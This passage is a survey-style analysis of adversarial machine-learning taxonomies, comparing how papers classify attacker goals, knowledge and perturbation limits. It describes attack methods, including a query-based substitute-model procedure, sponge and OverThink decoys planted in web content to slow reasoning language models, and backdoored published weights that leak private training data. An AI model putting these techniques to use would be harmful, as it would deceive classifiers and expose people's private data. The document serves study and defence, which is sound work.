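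The 2010 paper contains two hypothetical attacks of this kind. In one, a system learns to recognize intrusions and blocks any computer that sends them. The attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, so the system blocks that computer. In the other, a spam filter uses image processing to read advertisements in attached pictures, which takes much longer than checking text. The attacker sends so many pictures that the filter delays or blocks other mail. Barreno and colleagues cite no actual example of either attack. Neither needs a classification error, because the intrusions are real and the filter may label every picture correctly.

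Ten years later, the second idea became a practical attack on neural networks. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao, Papernot and colleagues looked for inputs that make a network use as much time and energy as possible. One version needs only measurements. It times the network on a set of inputs, keeps the slowest, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. Another version uses the network's gradients to find inputs that activate as many units as possible, because some hardware saves work by skipping zero activations.

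Language models were especially vulnerable, since an odd string of characters can break into many more pieces than ordinary text and can lead to a longer output. Sponge examples often increased the time and energy these models used by a factor of 30. They raised the response time of Microsoft's online translator from about a millisecond to six seconds. They affected image classifiers much less. NCC Group, an information-security company, has since listed sponge attacks under denial of service in a paper on practical attacks on machine learning.

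Attackers can waste more computation when a language model reasons at length before it answers. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid decoy problems in public web content that such a model might consult while answering a question. The model worked on the decoys in its reasoning, then answered the user's question appropriately. The attack slowed models by up to 18 times on one set of questions and up to 46 times on another. A user would see a correct answer that took far too long, and the operator would pay for the extra computation. Because the answer would be correct, a scheme based on false positives and false negatives could not record the attack.

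The lower empty cell, privacy at training time, arguably should not have been empty. The 2011 scheme of Huang and colleagues allowed for such attacks, and Hitaj and colleagues had already carried one out on collaborative learning. Papernot and colleagues had excluded the category because they considered it a matter of access control.

*Truth Serum* (2022), by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, is the clearest case against that view. The attacker cannot read the training data and can only contribute examples and later query the finished model. To find out whether a particular record is in the training set, he adds copies of it with a wrong label. If the true record is absent, the model learns the wrong label easily, but if it is present, it contradicts the copies and has an unusually strong effect on the model's answer, which the attacker can detect. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data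 made attacks that infer private information one to two orders of magnitude more successful. The data would leak even if access control worked perfectly, because the attacker never opens a forbidden file.

An attacker can also tamper with a model before its victim trains it. Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) how to alter the weights of a published model so that it stores individual examples when someone else trains it further on private data. The attacker can then recover those examples from the resulting model. In both attacks, the attacker interferes before or during training and extracts the secret afterwards. Both belong in the lower row of the grid because an attack's row depends on what the attacker controls, but a defender who watches only the training stage would not see any data leave.

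### Two meanings of "targeted"

In the older taxonomy, a targeted attack is aimed at a particular input or a small set of inputs, and sometimes at a particular victim. In the literature on deep networks, a targeted attack makes a model give a particular wrong answer. Akhtar and Mian define the term this way in their glossary. They call an attack non-targeted when the attacker accepts any incorrect label.

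Yuan and colleagues use "targeted" in two senses within a single survey. They summarize the older specificity axis correctly, but in their own taxonomy they define a targeted attack as one that steers the network to a specific class, and they do not mention the change.

The newer meaning matters only when there are more than two classes, as formulas given by Biggio and Roli show. Let $f_l(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives class $l$ for an input $x$, and let $k$ be the true class. An attacker who accepts any error looks for an altered input $x'$, within his limits, that solves

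$$\max_{x'} \;\Big[\max_{l\neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x')\Big]$$

He raises the score of whichever wrong class comes closest. An attacker who insists on the class $t$ solves

$$\max_{x'} \;\Big[f_t(x') - \max_{l\neq t} f_l(x')\Big]$$

The attacker who wants class $t$ has to raise its score above those of all the other classes. If there are only two classes, both expressions reduce to $f_t(x') - f_k(x')$, and the attackers want the same thing. Their goals differ when there are more classes, as with the 28 household objects that the iCub robot classifies. In Biggio and Roli's example, the attacker wants the robot to classify a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup, and he gains nothing if the robot classifies it as a hair sprayer.

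They therefore use two terms. Attack specificity keeps the older meaning and runs from targeted to indiscriminate. Error specificity is specific when the attacker wants one particular wrong class and generic when any wrong class will do. In a footnote, they explain that they don't follow another paper's use of "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors because readers could confuse the two meanings.

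An attacker who poisons training data can also aim for either generic or specific errors. In the standard attack, he aims for generic errors by maximizing the model's loss on clean data. If he wants specific errors, he first relabels the clean data with the classes he wants the model to predict, for example by labeling every handwritten 4 as a 9. He then chooses training examples that minimize the model's loss on the relabeled data.

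Yuan and colleagues call non-targeted attacks easier because the attacker has more wrong answers to choose from. But the resulting error can be trivial. Akhtar and Mian mention that an attack may lead a network to misclassify one breed of dog as another, which would rarely matter. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this by aiming for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Their method targets a specific error, but the attacker does not choose the class and may have no use for it.

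Papernot and colleagues call an attack a "source-target misclassification" when the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives, and a simple misclassification when he does not. They report that other researchers call these attacks "targeted" and "untargeted". The longer name is useful because it mentions the source, the input the attacker starts with. However, the SoK has no separate category for an attacker who chooses the label but does not care about the source.

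Chakraborty and colleagues list four attacker goals: confidence reduction; misclassification, in which a stop sign becomes anything else; targeted misclassification, in which any image becomes a "go" sign; and source/target misclassification, in which a stop sign becomes a "go" sign. They rank these goals on a single scale of increasing difficulty. In Biggio and Roli's terms, the last two both require a specific error but differ in attack specificity, so the scale combines error specificity and attack specificity.

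The order also depends on what "any image" means. The attacker's task is easier than starting with a given stop sign if he may pick whichever image is easiest to turn into a "go" sign, but harder if he must turn every image into one. Only the easier version fits the survey's ranking. The older term "indiscriminate" has the same ambiguity. For Barreno and colleagues, an indiscriminate spammer succeeds if any one of his messages gets past the filter, while an indiscriminate attacker who wants to block legitimate mail must block a great deal of it. The spammer's job is therefore easier than getting one particular email through, but the other attacker's job is harder than blocking one particular email.

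The images of Nguyen and colleagues were also hard to place on this axis. Yuan and colleagues list the attack as non-targeted, which they define as accepting any class except the original one. But these images have no original class, and the algorithm searches for the best image for each class separately, so the attack should be listed as targeted under the survey's own definition.

### One face-recognition system, four attacks

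Suppose a company's entrance has a camera that matches faces to a list of employees. Mara is an employee and Jonas is the director. All but the last of the attacks below could use patterned glasses like those Sharif and colleagues designed. The last might use poisoned training photographs.

| Attack | Attack specificity | Error specificity | Usual term in the deep-learning surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
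| Mara wears glasses that make the system take her for Jonas | Targeted | Specific | Targeted |
| Mara wears glasses that make the system take her for anyone but herself | Targeted | Generic | Non-targeted |
| A criminal sells glasses that make any wearer pass for Jonas | Indiscriminate | Specific | Targeted |
| A saboteur makes the system misidentify everybody, no matter as whom | Indiscriminate | Generic | Non-targeted |

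The first attack is impersonation and the second is dodging, in the terms Yuan and colleagues use for face recognition. They present impersonation as an example of a targeted attack and dodging as an example of a non-targeted one. Under the older taxonomy, both would be targeted, since both concern Mara's face. The two vocabularies contradict each other in the middle two rows, and a reader who met the word "targeted" in a 2017 paper had to check the definitions to tell which of the two attacks it meant.

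The two attacks require different things of the attacker. Mara can try out glasses on her own face until a pair works. The criminal's glasses have to work on faces he has never seen, so they resemble a physical version of universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on most inputs. Neither "source-target misclassification" nor the newer sense of "targeted" distinguishes the two attacks. The difference also matters to the company, because dismissing Mara ends her attack but not the criminal's.

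The third row also exposes a weakness in the scheme of Biggio and Roli. They define a targeted attack as one on a specific set of samples and add that its purpose is to target a given user or service. The two parts of this definition agree in most applications, but they conflict here. The glasses work on any face, which makes the attack indiscriminate, but they always harm Jonas, which makes it targeted. Because the classes in face recognition are people, the person chosen as the wrong answer is also a victim. Biggio and Roli separated the input from the error, but they still used one term for both the input and the victim, as the Berkeley group had done in 2006.

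## What the attacker knows

If Mara has a copy of the company's face-recognition model, she can compute a pattern for her glasses at home. Without a copy, she has to experiment at the entrance or practise on another model. The older taxonomy's three axes do not distinguish these two situations. The Berkeley group usually assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm, so an axis for knowledge would have done little to distinguish attackers. The extensions of 2011 and 2014 treated knowledge separately, but it became a standard way of classifying attacks only with the surveys of 2016–2018.

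Deep networks made the question more pressing. Most attacks on them follow the gradient, which an attacker can compute exactly only if he has the model's parameters. Companies had begun to sell access to models that customers could query but not inspect. Yuan and colleagues list seven such services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Keeping the parameters secret does not reliably protect these models, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others, a property called transferability. An attacker can therefore prepare them on a model of his own. The surveys had to distinguish attackers who have the model from those who do not.

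### Known parts and estimated parts

Biggio and Roli give the most formal version. They describe an attacker's knowledge by four components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the features, $f$ the learning algorithm and the objective it minimizes, and $w$ the parameters it has learned. A hat over a component means the attacker has only an estimate of it. Replacing known components with estimates produces four settings.

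| Setting | Colour | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | White box | $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | Gray box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat w)$ |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | Gray box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat f, \hat w)$ |
| "Zero knowledge" | Black box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat f, \hat w)$ |

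In the surrogate-data setting, a spammer knows which words the filter uses and what kind of classifier it is. He collects his own set of emails, perhaps has the filter label them, and trains a classifier of the same kind. In the surrogate-learner setting, he also has to guess the kind of classifier. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors, which used a substitute classifier, belongs to the surrogate-data setting.

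The surrogate-learner setting also includes attackers who know the algorithm but cannot easily optimize against it. A decision tree, for example, has no useful gradient, so even an attacker with a complete copy of one might prefer to attack a smoother model and hope the result transfers to the tree. Biggio and Roli class this attacker as having limited knowledge, although he lacks a convenient method rather than information about the model.

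The four settings also leave out a plausible attacker, one who has $w$ but not $\mathcal{D}$. In the SoK, Papernot and colleagues point out that companies compress models and install them on smartphones, where someone may recover the parameters by reverse engineering. Biggio and Roli's gray box is broad enough to include this attacker, but for evasion he is about as dangerous as one with perfect knowledge, because he can compute the gradient with respect to an input from the model alone. Lacking the data would hinder a poisoner much more, since he has to predict what model the learner will produce from them.

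The 2014 framework counted feedback from the classifier as knowledge, but $\theta$ does not include it. Biggio and Roli discuss it in the text as something the attacker may be able to get. Two attackers can therefore have the same $\theta$ even if one can query the target thousands of times and the other never can.

### Nobody knows nothing

Biggio and Roli put a hat on every component of the last setting and leave none blank, because they do not believe that an attacker can know nothing. Anyone who attacks a classifier knows what it is for. If it tells animals apart, its training set contains pictures of animals, so the attacker knows what kind of data to collect without having seen the training images.

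The attacker also needs some idea of which features the model uses, or his changes may have no effect. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that judges programs by how they behave when run. Inserting code that never executes will not change this detector's decision, so the attacker has to know, or find out, that it uses behaviour and not the text of the program. The problem hardly arises with images, since everybody knows that the network's inputs are pixels.

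The objection is sound, and a well-known "black-box" attack on malware detectors illustrates it. Yuan and colleagues describe MalGAN, which trains a substitute detector and relies on transferability to fool the real one, but they add that the attacker must know the features the real detector uses. That makes it a gray-box attack by Biggio and Roli's definitions.

### Training a substitute by asking questions

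The attack that tested these categories most severely came from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker can send inputs to a model and see the label it returns for each. He does not see probabilities, parameters or the training set. He proceeds as follows:

1. He collects a few realistic inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
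2. He chooses a design for his substitute that suits the task. For images, this would be a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns.
3. He sends the inputs to the target and records its labels.
4. He trains the substitute on the inputs with those labels.
5. He makes a slightly altered copy of each input, adds the copies to the set, and goes back to step 3.

The fifth step determines what he asks next. Let $S_k$ be the set of inputs after $k$ rounds, $\tilde O(x)$ the target's label for $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]$ the gradient of the substitute's score for that label. The next set is

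$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{\, x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big) : x \in S_k \,\}$$

The attacker moves each copy by a small step $\lambda$ in a direction to which the substitute is sensitive. The target's labels are most informative there, because the substitute's answers are changing and may be wrong. The attacker's aim is to match the target's decision boundaries, which is more important than high accuracy on the task.

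After several rounds, the attacker has a model whose parameters he knows completely. He uses an ordinary white-box method to compute adversarial examples against it and sends them to the target.

For the main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, which trained a network on them and kept its design hidden. The network classified about 95% of ordinary digits correctly. The attackers began with 150 images from the same collection that the network had not trained on. In the final attack, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network misclassified 84.24% of the altered images.

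The starting images may have resembled the training data too closely, so the researchers repeated the attack with 100 digits they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute recognized only 67% of ordinary test digits, compared with 81% for the first, yet the target still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. An attacker apparently needs examples of the same kind of input, but they do not have to come from the same source as the target's training data.

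The attacker does need realistic inputs, however. When the researchers chose their queries by adding random noise, the substitutes failed to learn. They also acknowledge that the attacker must know roughly what the target takes as input and what it outputs. Their experiment therefore supports Biggio and Roli's objection, even though they call the attack black-box in the paper's title.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the attack to other kinds of models. They used 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute to make an Amazon-hosted model misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and a Google-hosted model misclassify 88.94%. The SoK cites the MetaMind and Amazon rates. These 2016 results are for small grayscale images and do not measure how vulnerable commercial services are in general.

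### Where white box begins

The surveys all use "white box" for attacks in which the attacker has complete knowledge of the target. Their classifications differ when the attacker knows a network's design, such as the number and type of its layers, but not its parameters.

| Survey | What a white-box attacker knows | Attacker who knows only the design |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Some information about the model or its training data | White box |
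| Biggio and Roli | Everything | Gray box |
| Yuan and colleagues | Everything | Fits neither definition |
| Akhtar and Mian | The complete model, in some cases also its training data | Black box |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | The complete model, its training algorithm and the data distribution | Fits neither definition |

The SoK calls an attacker "white box" if they have some information, while the other four surveys reserve the term for complete or nearly complete knowledge. The same attacker can therefore be white box in the SoK and black box in Akhtar and Mian. Chakraborty and colleagues otherwise followed the SoK closely, but they described white-box attackers as having "total knowledge".

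Only Akhtar and Mian discuss the disagreement. They report that some researchers allow a black-box attacker to know the target's training procedure or design, but not its parameters. Others call an attack "semi-black-box" if it uses any information about the target. Akhtar and Mian choose the first convention. It is clear to apply, because it depends only on whether the attacker has the parameters, but it puts very different attackers under one label.

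Yuan and colleagues use an even simpler two-way split. Their black-box attacker is an ordinary user who sees only the output, either a label or a confidence score. Their table lists fifteen works as white-box and four as black-box, with one work in both groups. It classifies two similar methods differently. Su and colleagues changed a single pixel with an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the network's outputs, and the table lists this attack as black-box. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their unrecognizable images in a similar way, by comparing the network's confidence scores, but the table lists their attack as white-box.

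The SoK's definition is broad, but its overview table is the most detailed of these schemes. It separates white-box from black-box attackers, then records whether they can supply the model's inputs directly, see its full output, and have training data. This allows for combinations that a single scale would miss, such as an attacker who has no model but plenty of data. The table contradicts the definition on such attackers. The definition counts anyone with information about the original training data as white-box, but the table lists several attackers with training data as black-box.

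### Three black boxes

Chakraborty and colleagues divide black-box attackers into three types by how they get the data for a local model, and they compare two of these types to attacks on ciphers.

A **non-adaptive** attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's training data. He trains a local model on this data and does not need to query the target before attacking it.

An **adaptive** attacker knows nothing about the training process but can submit any input and see its label. Chakraborty and colleagues compare this to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages and receives their encrypted versions.

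A **strict** black-box attacker has a collection of inputs with the target's outputs but cannot choose the inputs. This is like a known-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker has some messages in both plain and encrypted form but did not select them. Chakraborty and colleagues expect the strict black-box attack to work best with a large collection.

The comparisons with codebreaking describe the attacker's access well, but they barely address how much he must recover. A codebreaker who recovers most of a key may still be unable to read anything, whereas a substitute model that agrees with the target on most inputs can be good enough. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that a black-box attacker does not try to learn the target's parameters. Their summary of the difference between black-box and white-box attacks limits black-box attackers to observing the network's output on inputs they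 have probed, which excludes their own non-adaptive type because that attacker does not probe the network.

### The substitute attack in five schemes

| Survey | Where the substitute attack belongs |
|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Cited under both the surrogate-learner setting and "zero knowledge" |
| Papernot and colleagues | Black box, "input x only", no training data |
| Yuan and colleagues | Black box by definition, but missing from the table of attacks |
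| Akhtar and Mian | Black box, in a section on real-world "cyberspace attacks" |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Adaptive in the text, "(Non)-Adaptive" in the table |

Biggio and Roli's double entry follows from their own argument. The attacker on MetaMind did not know the algorithm or the parameters, but he knew that the inputs were pixels. His $\mathcal{X}$ should therefore have no hat, which makes this a gray-box attack with a surrogate learner. The same procedure would belong in the last setting if it were used against a malware detector with unknown features.

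The SoK's table puts an attacker who sees only the winning label under "input x only" because the survey usually treats a classifier's output as a list of probabilities, which this attacker does not see. He still sees the winning labels, and he needs them to label his training set.

Yuan and colleagues probably left the attack out of their table because it is a way of using other methods. The attacker uses a white-box method to compute adversarial examples against a model he knows completely, then uses them on a model he cannot inspect. The attack can therefore be correctly classified as white-box, by how the examples are computed, or as black-box, by what the attacker knows about the target. Akhtar and Mian also omit the attack from their summary table. They describe all three commercial targets as neural networks, but Papernot and colleagues did not know what Google used and found that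 Amazon used logistic regression.

The label "(Non)-Adaptive" is harder to defend. The attacker chooses each round of queries using the results of earlier rounds, so the attack is fully adaptive. Chakraborty and colleagues use it in the text as their main example of an adaptive attack, but their table lists the follow-up, which uses the same procedure, as simply non-adaptive.

### What missing knowledge costs

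An attacker knows his substitute completely, so comparing its errors with the target's shows roughly how much not knowing the target weakens his attack. In a second test by Papernot and colleagues, the target recognized 43 kinds of traffic sign. Nearly 99% or more of the altered signs fooled the substitutes they were made on, but only 64% to 69% fooled the target. An attacker who has only the target's labels, and not its parameters, clearly succeeds less often, but the target is still not safe.

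Knowing the target's design also helped. Papernot and colleagues attacked one digit classifier through nine substitutes, one of which copied its design. Examples made with that substitute fooled the target 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for the other eight. The largest drop came from removing the convolutional layers. The researchers conclude that the choice of design has a limited impact. That is fair if the question is whether the attack works at all, but a gain of ten percentage points over the best alternative justifies a category between white-box and black-box.

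The type of model matters even more in some pairings. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate batches of 10,000 digits. Examples made on one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and for deep networks the rate was at least 49%. In a separate test across types, a support vector machine misclassified 91% of the examples made for a logistic regression, while a deep network misclassified no more than 38% from any source. The Amazon attack used a logistic regression against a logistic regression, the easiest pairing in the first test, so its 96% rate is a poor guide to what an attacker who guesses the wrong type can expect.

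Guessing the wrong type of model can also make the copy less faithful. Support vector machines trained on queries agreed with another support vector machine on about 80% of test digits, but with a deep network or a logistic regression on only 12%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Deep networks were much better general-purpose substitutes, matching most types of target on 77% to 83% of digits, though a decision tree on only 48%. Close agreement was not essential to the attack, however. In the traffic-sign test, the least accurate substitute's adversarial examples transferred as well as the others' or better.

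Whether the attacker sees probabilities or just labels determines which attacks he can use. With probabilities, he can estimate a gradient without a substitute model by slightly raising and lowering each pixel in turn and comparing the resulting probabilities. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and colleagues that does this. Estimating the full gradient for a 28-by-28-pixel digit would take 1,568 queries, almost twice as many as the attackers used to build their substitute for Amazon's model. The method fails with labels alone, because a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the label. Of the five surveys, only the SoK distinguishes between these two kinds of access, which it does in its table.

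None of the schemes classifies attacks by the number of queries, although it is a practical limit and the SoK recommends it for comparing attacks. In the basic procedure the set doubles every round, so 100 starting images lead to 102,400 queries after ten rounds. Extending only 400 randomly chosen inputs in each round after the third reduces this to 3,600, and the substitute matches the target only modestly less well. A service that charges for queries or watches for unusual customers might notice an attacker who sends 102,400 queries but miss one who sends 3,600.

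Other distinctions change only the name in this case. Attackers already know that an image classifier reads pixels, so for images a gray-box attacker with a surrogate learner is no different from a "zero-knowledge" attacker, though the distinction is important for malware. An attacker who knows the design but not the parameters may be called white-box, gray-box, black-box or semi-black-box, but the label doesn't affect the result.

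### Why less knowledge sometimes works better

In the SoK, Papernot and colleagues explain transferability by the size of the regions where models make mistakes. These regions extend in many directions, so those of two models are likely to overlap, and two models that do the same task about equally well probably have similar boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues found, as Yuan and colleagues report, that the distance from an input to a model's boundary was on average larger than the gap between two models' boundaries in the same direction, so a change big enough to cross one boundary will usually cross the other. Tramèr and colleagues also found a counter-example, so transferability may not be inevitable.

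Biggio and Roli use perfect knowledge to estimate the worst case, though white-box attacks don't always do more damage than black-box ones. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on adversarial examples resisted white-box attacks better than they resisted examples transferred from other models. The training had masked the networks' gradients, and an attacker can get round this by training a substitute model, as he can with defensive distillation. An attacker with perfect knowledge could train a substitute too, so he is still stronger than one who knows less.

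## How much the attacker may change

Mara can put her pattern only on the frames of her glasses, even with a complete copy of the company's model. Earlier models of the attacker, from Lowd and Meek's costs to the 2014 framework, included limits of this kind, and the size of the change was only one of them.

The size of the change became much more important with adversarial images, because people were surprised by how small the changes were. Yuan and colleagues classify adversarial examples by threat model, perturbation and benchmark (the datasets and networks researchers use for testing). They therefore treat perturbation separately from the threat model, although how much an attacker can change is part of what the attacker can do.

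### Measuring a change

A grayscale image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, and the perturbation $r$ is the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Researchers commonly measure its size in three ways:

- $\ell_0$ is the number of pixels that changed at all.
- $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length of the whole list, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |r_i|$.

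The general formula is

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

which gives $\ell_2$ for $p=2$ and approaches $\ell_\infty$ as $p$ grows. With $p=1$ it gives the sum of the absolute changes. Strictly speaking, $\ell_0$ is not a norm, but papers usually treat it as one.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the measure. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 on all three measures. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 784 on $\ell_0$, 2.8 on $\ell_2$ and 0.1 on $\ell_\infty$. The single white pixel is therefore the smaller change on $\ell_0$ and $\ell_2$, but it is ten times larger on $\ell_\infty$. Biggio and Roli write that attacks limited by $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ tend to blur the whole image slightly, while attacks limited by $\ell_1$ leave a few strong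 specks, like grains of salt and pepper.

None of these measures matches human vision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ but defends them because each defines a threat model exactly. Yuan and colleagues list one alternative, a perceptual score that lines up the altered image with the original before comparing their structure, so that a slight shift or rotation doesn't count as a large change. Only one of the eighteen works in their table uses it.

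### Scope, limit and measure

Yuan and colleagues divide the perturbation dimension into three parts. Measurement is the choice of norm or other score for the size of the change. Scope is whether the attacker computes a new perturbation for each input (individual) or a single one that can be added to any input (universal). Limitation is whether the attack makes the change as small as possible or only keeps it under a cap.

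Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations for deep networks. They looked for a single perturbation $\eta$ that satisfies

$$\|\eta\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(f(x+\eta)\neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $x$ is a random image and $f(x)$ is the network's label for it. The cap is $\epsilon$, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the attack may fail. Their method goes through a set of sample images, finds the smallest change that would push each one across the network's boundary, adds it to the running total, and stops once the total fools enough of the images. A small part of the dataset was enough, and the resulting perturbations also worked well across several popular network designs.

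An attacker with a universal perturbation doesn't need to see an input before attacking it, which helps if he can't predict what a camera will record. Scope resembles the older axis of attack specificity, which describes what the attacker wants rather than how he gets it. An indiscriminate attacker can still compute a separate change for each image. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy written with self-driving cars in mind, added a contextual scope between individual and universal, for perturbations that work only in certain situations, such as snowy or rainy days.

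The survey's table applies the limitation category poorly. It lists ten works as minimizing the change, five as capping it and four as setting no limit, counting one work twice. Three of the four "unlimited" works change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, which is a cap on $\ell_\infty$. The table also lists the universal attack as minimizing the change, although its formula contains a cap. Moving these four works to the capped group leaves nine in each of the two main groups. The measurement column is also wrong in listing under $\ell_2$ an attack that Papernot and colleagues describe as minimizing the number of changed features, which is $\ell_0$.

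### Changes that a distance cannot describe

Biggio and Roli start from a more general idea. For them, the attacker has some initial samples and a set $\Phi$ of permitted versions of them, and the best attack is whichever permitted version serves his goal best. In their attacks on trained models, two constraints usually define the set:

$$d(x,x') \le d_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad x_{\text{lb}} \le x' \le x_{\text{ub}}$$

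The first constraint caps the total change. The second, called a box constraint, gives every feature its own lower and upper bound. It can keep pixels between 0 and 255, and it can fix some of them in place by setting both bounds to the original value. This can describe an attacker who can put stickers on an object but can't repaint the scenery behind it.

The box constraint also suits malware. The attacker can usually add content but not remove it, as in the 2013 attack on PDF files. In malware, the additions are instructions that never run, and setting each feature's lower bound to its original count rules out removal. The requirement that the altered program still do its damage is harder to express as bounds, because it depends on the whole program rather than on each count separately. Biggio and Roli therefore say that the permitted set translates into limits on feature values only in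 some cases.

For malware, distance from the original program is a poor guide to which changes are practical for an attacker. Deleting one instruction may break the program, while an attacker can add a thousand instructions that do nothing with almost no effort.

Papernot and colleagues mention the same problem more briefly. Their formula requires the altered input to stay in the input domain, so it must be something the model could receive. They add that malware detectors often have discrete features, only some of which the attacker can easily change, so an attack that alters few features is especially useful there. Physical attacks face a similar limit, because the change must still work after a camera captures it.

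Tests that ignore such limits can mislead. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), domain rules gave substantial protection against attacks that ignored them, but an attack designed to obey them still succeeded with both individual and universal perturbations. A system may therefore withstand the usual attacks only because they produce inputs that could never occur.

### Four numbers for one classifier

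A linear classifier with two features shows what the different limits mean. Suppose a malware detector computes

$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$$

and blocks a program if the result is positive. A certain program scores 5. The attacker wants to bring the score down to zero, the boundary, and then slightly past it.

| Limit on the attacker | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | How he makes it |
|---|---|---|
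| Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) | 1 | Lowers the features by 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Largest change to any feature ($\ell_\infty$) | 5/7, about 0.71 | Lowers both features by 5/7 |
| One feature only ($\ell_0 = 1$) | 1.25 | Lowers the second feature |

In each case, the change the attacker needs is the score divided by a measure of the weights. For $\ell_2$, the measure is their Euclidean length, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. For $\ell_\infty$, it is their sum, 7, because the attacker can change both features by the full amount allowed. If the attacker can change only one feature, it is the larger weight, 4.

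The figure of 5/7 matters to a defender who expects small changes to every feature, since the decision is safe as long as no feature moves by more than that. The figure of 1 applies when the attacker has a total budget to divide freely between the features. The figure of 1.25 shows that the second feature is the one to protect. If the defender can lock it, the attacker has to lower the first by 5/3, or about 1.67. The $\ell_0$ distance alone would be less useful, because it shows only that changing one feature is enough, not how far that feature has to move.

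If the features are instruction counts that the attacker can only increase, all three distances are irrelevant. Both weights are positive, so anything he adds raises the score, and he can't evade this detector.

The gap between the measures grows with the number of features. If a linear classifier has 784 weights, each 1 or −1, changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 7.84, whereas turning one pixel from black to white moves it by only 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this as a reason why many inputs help the attacker, who chooses the sign of each small change so that they all push the score the same way.

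Now suppose the attacker may change the features by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 2. He lowers them by 1.2 and 1.6, in the same direction as before, and brings the score to −5. The detector then classifies the program as harmless with the same confidence as it originally classified it as malicious.

### Should the change be as small as possible?

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who were not testing security. A real attacker with a perturbation budget of 2 has no reason to stop at 1. He wants to be sure of the result, so he will use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli call this a maximum-confidence attack.

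The extra distance gives the attacker a margin for error. If he has worked with a substitute model and the real detector scores every program one point higher, the minimal change leaves his program at 1, and the detector blocks it. The larger change takes it to −4. The same margin would get him past a detector that sends programs with doubtful scores, say between −2 and 2, to a human analyst. Biggio and Roli cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to break several defences proposed against minimally perturbed examples.

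Minimal perturbations are still a good measure of sensitivity, as Biggio and Roli agree. They also don't depend on the scale of the model's scores. Multiplying both weights and the constant $b$ by ten would leave every decision of the detector unchanged. The program's score would rise from 5 to 50, and the attacker with a budget of 2 would reach −50, but the distance to the boundary would still be 1. Raw scores from two models may therefore be a poor guide to which is easier to fool, while distances are comparable as long as the features are the same.

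Biggio and Roli recommend testing security with a security evaluation curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the attacker's strength increases. Strength can be measured as the permitted distance or, for poisoning, the number of malicious training examples. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, one is more accurate without an attack but loses accuracy quickly as the attack gets stronger, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the other. Their group had already compared spam filters this way in a 2014 experiment.

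A curve should also show where the attack becomes obvious. In the experiment on the iCub robot's vision, the changes became barely visible once the $\ell_2$ distance exceeded 150 to 200. Biggio and Roli warn that this range depends on image size. The same change to each pixel produces twice the $\ell_2$ distance in an image with four times as many pixels.

They object that minimal perturbations support guarantees only against an average level of change, not against the worst case. An average can hide vulnerable inputs. Suppose that every input to one classifier is at distance 1 from the boundary, while half the inputs to another are at 0.1 and half at 1.9. The average distance is 1 for both. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot make the first classifier misjudge any input, but can make the second misjudge half its inputs.

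But nobody has to take the average. If $d^*(x_i)$ is the smallest change that makes the classifier $f$ mislabel the input $x_i$, whose true label is $y_i$, then the accuracy under attack at any budget $\epsilon$ is

$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ d^*(x_i) > \epsilon\big]$$

The minimal distances therefore determine the entire curve. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) points out that using them also takes less computation, because a minimum-norm attack gives the curve in one run, while a maximum-confidence attack must be run separately for every budget.

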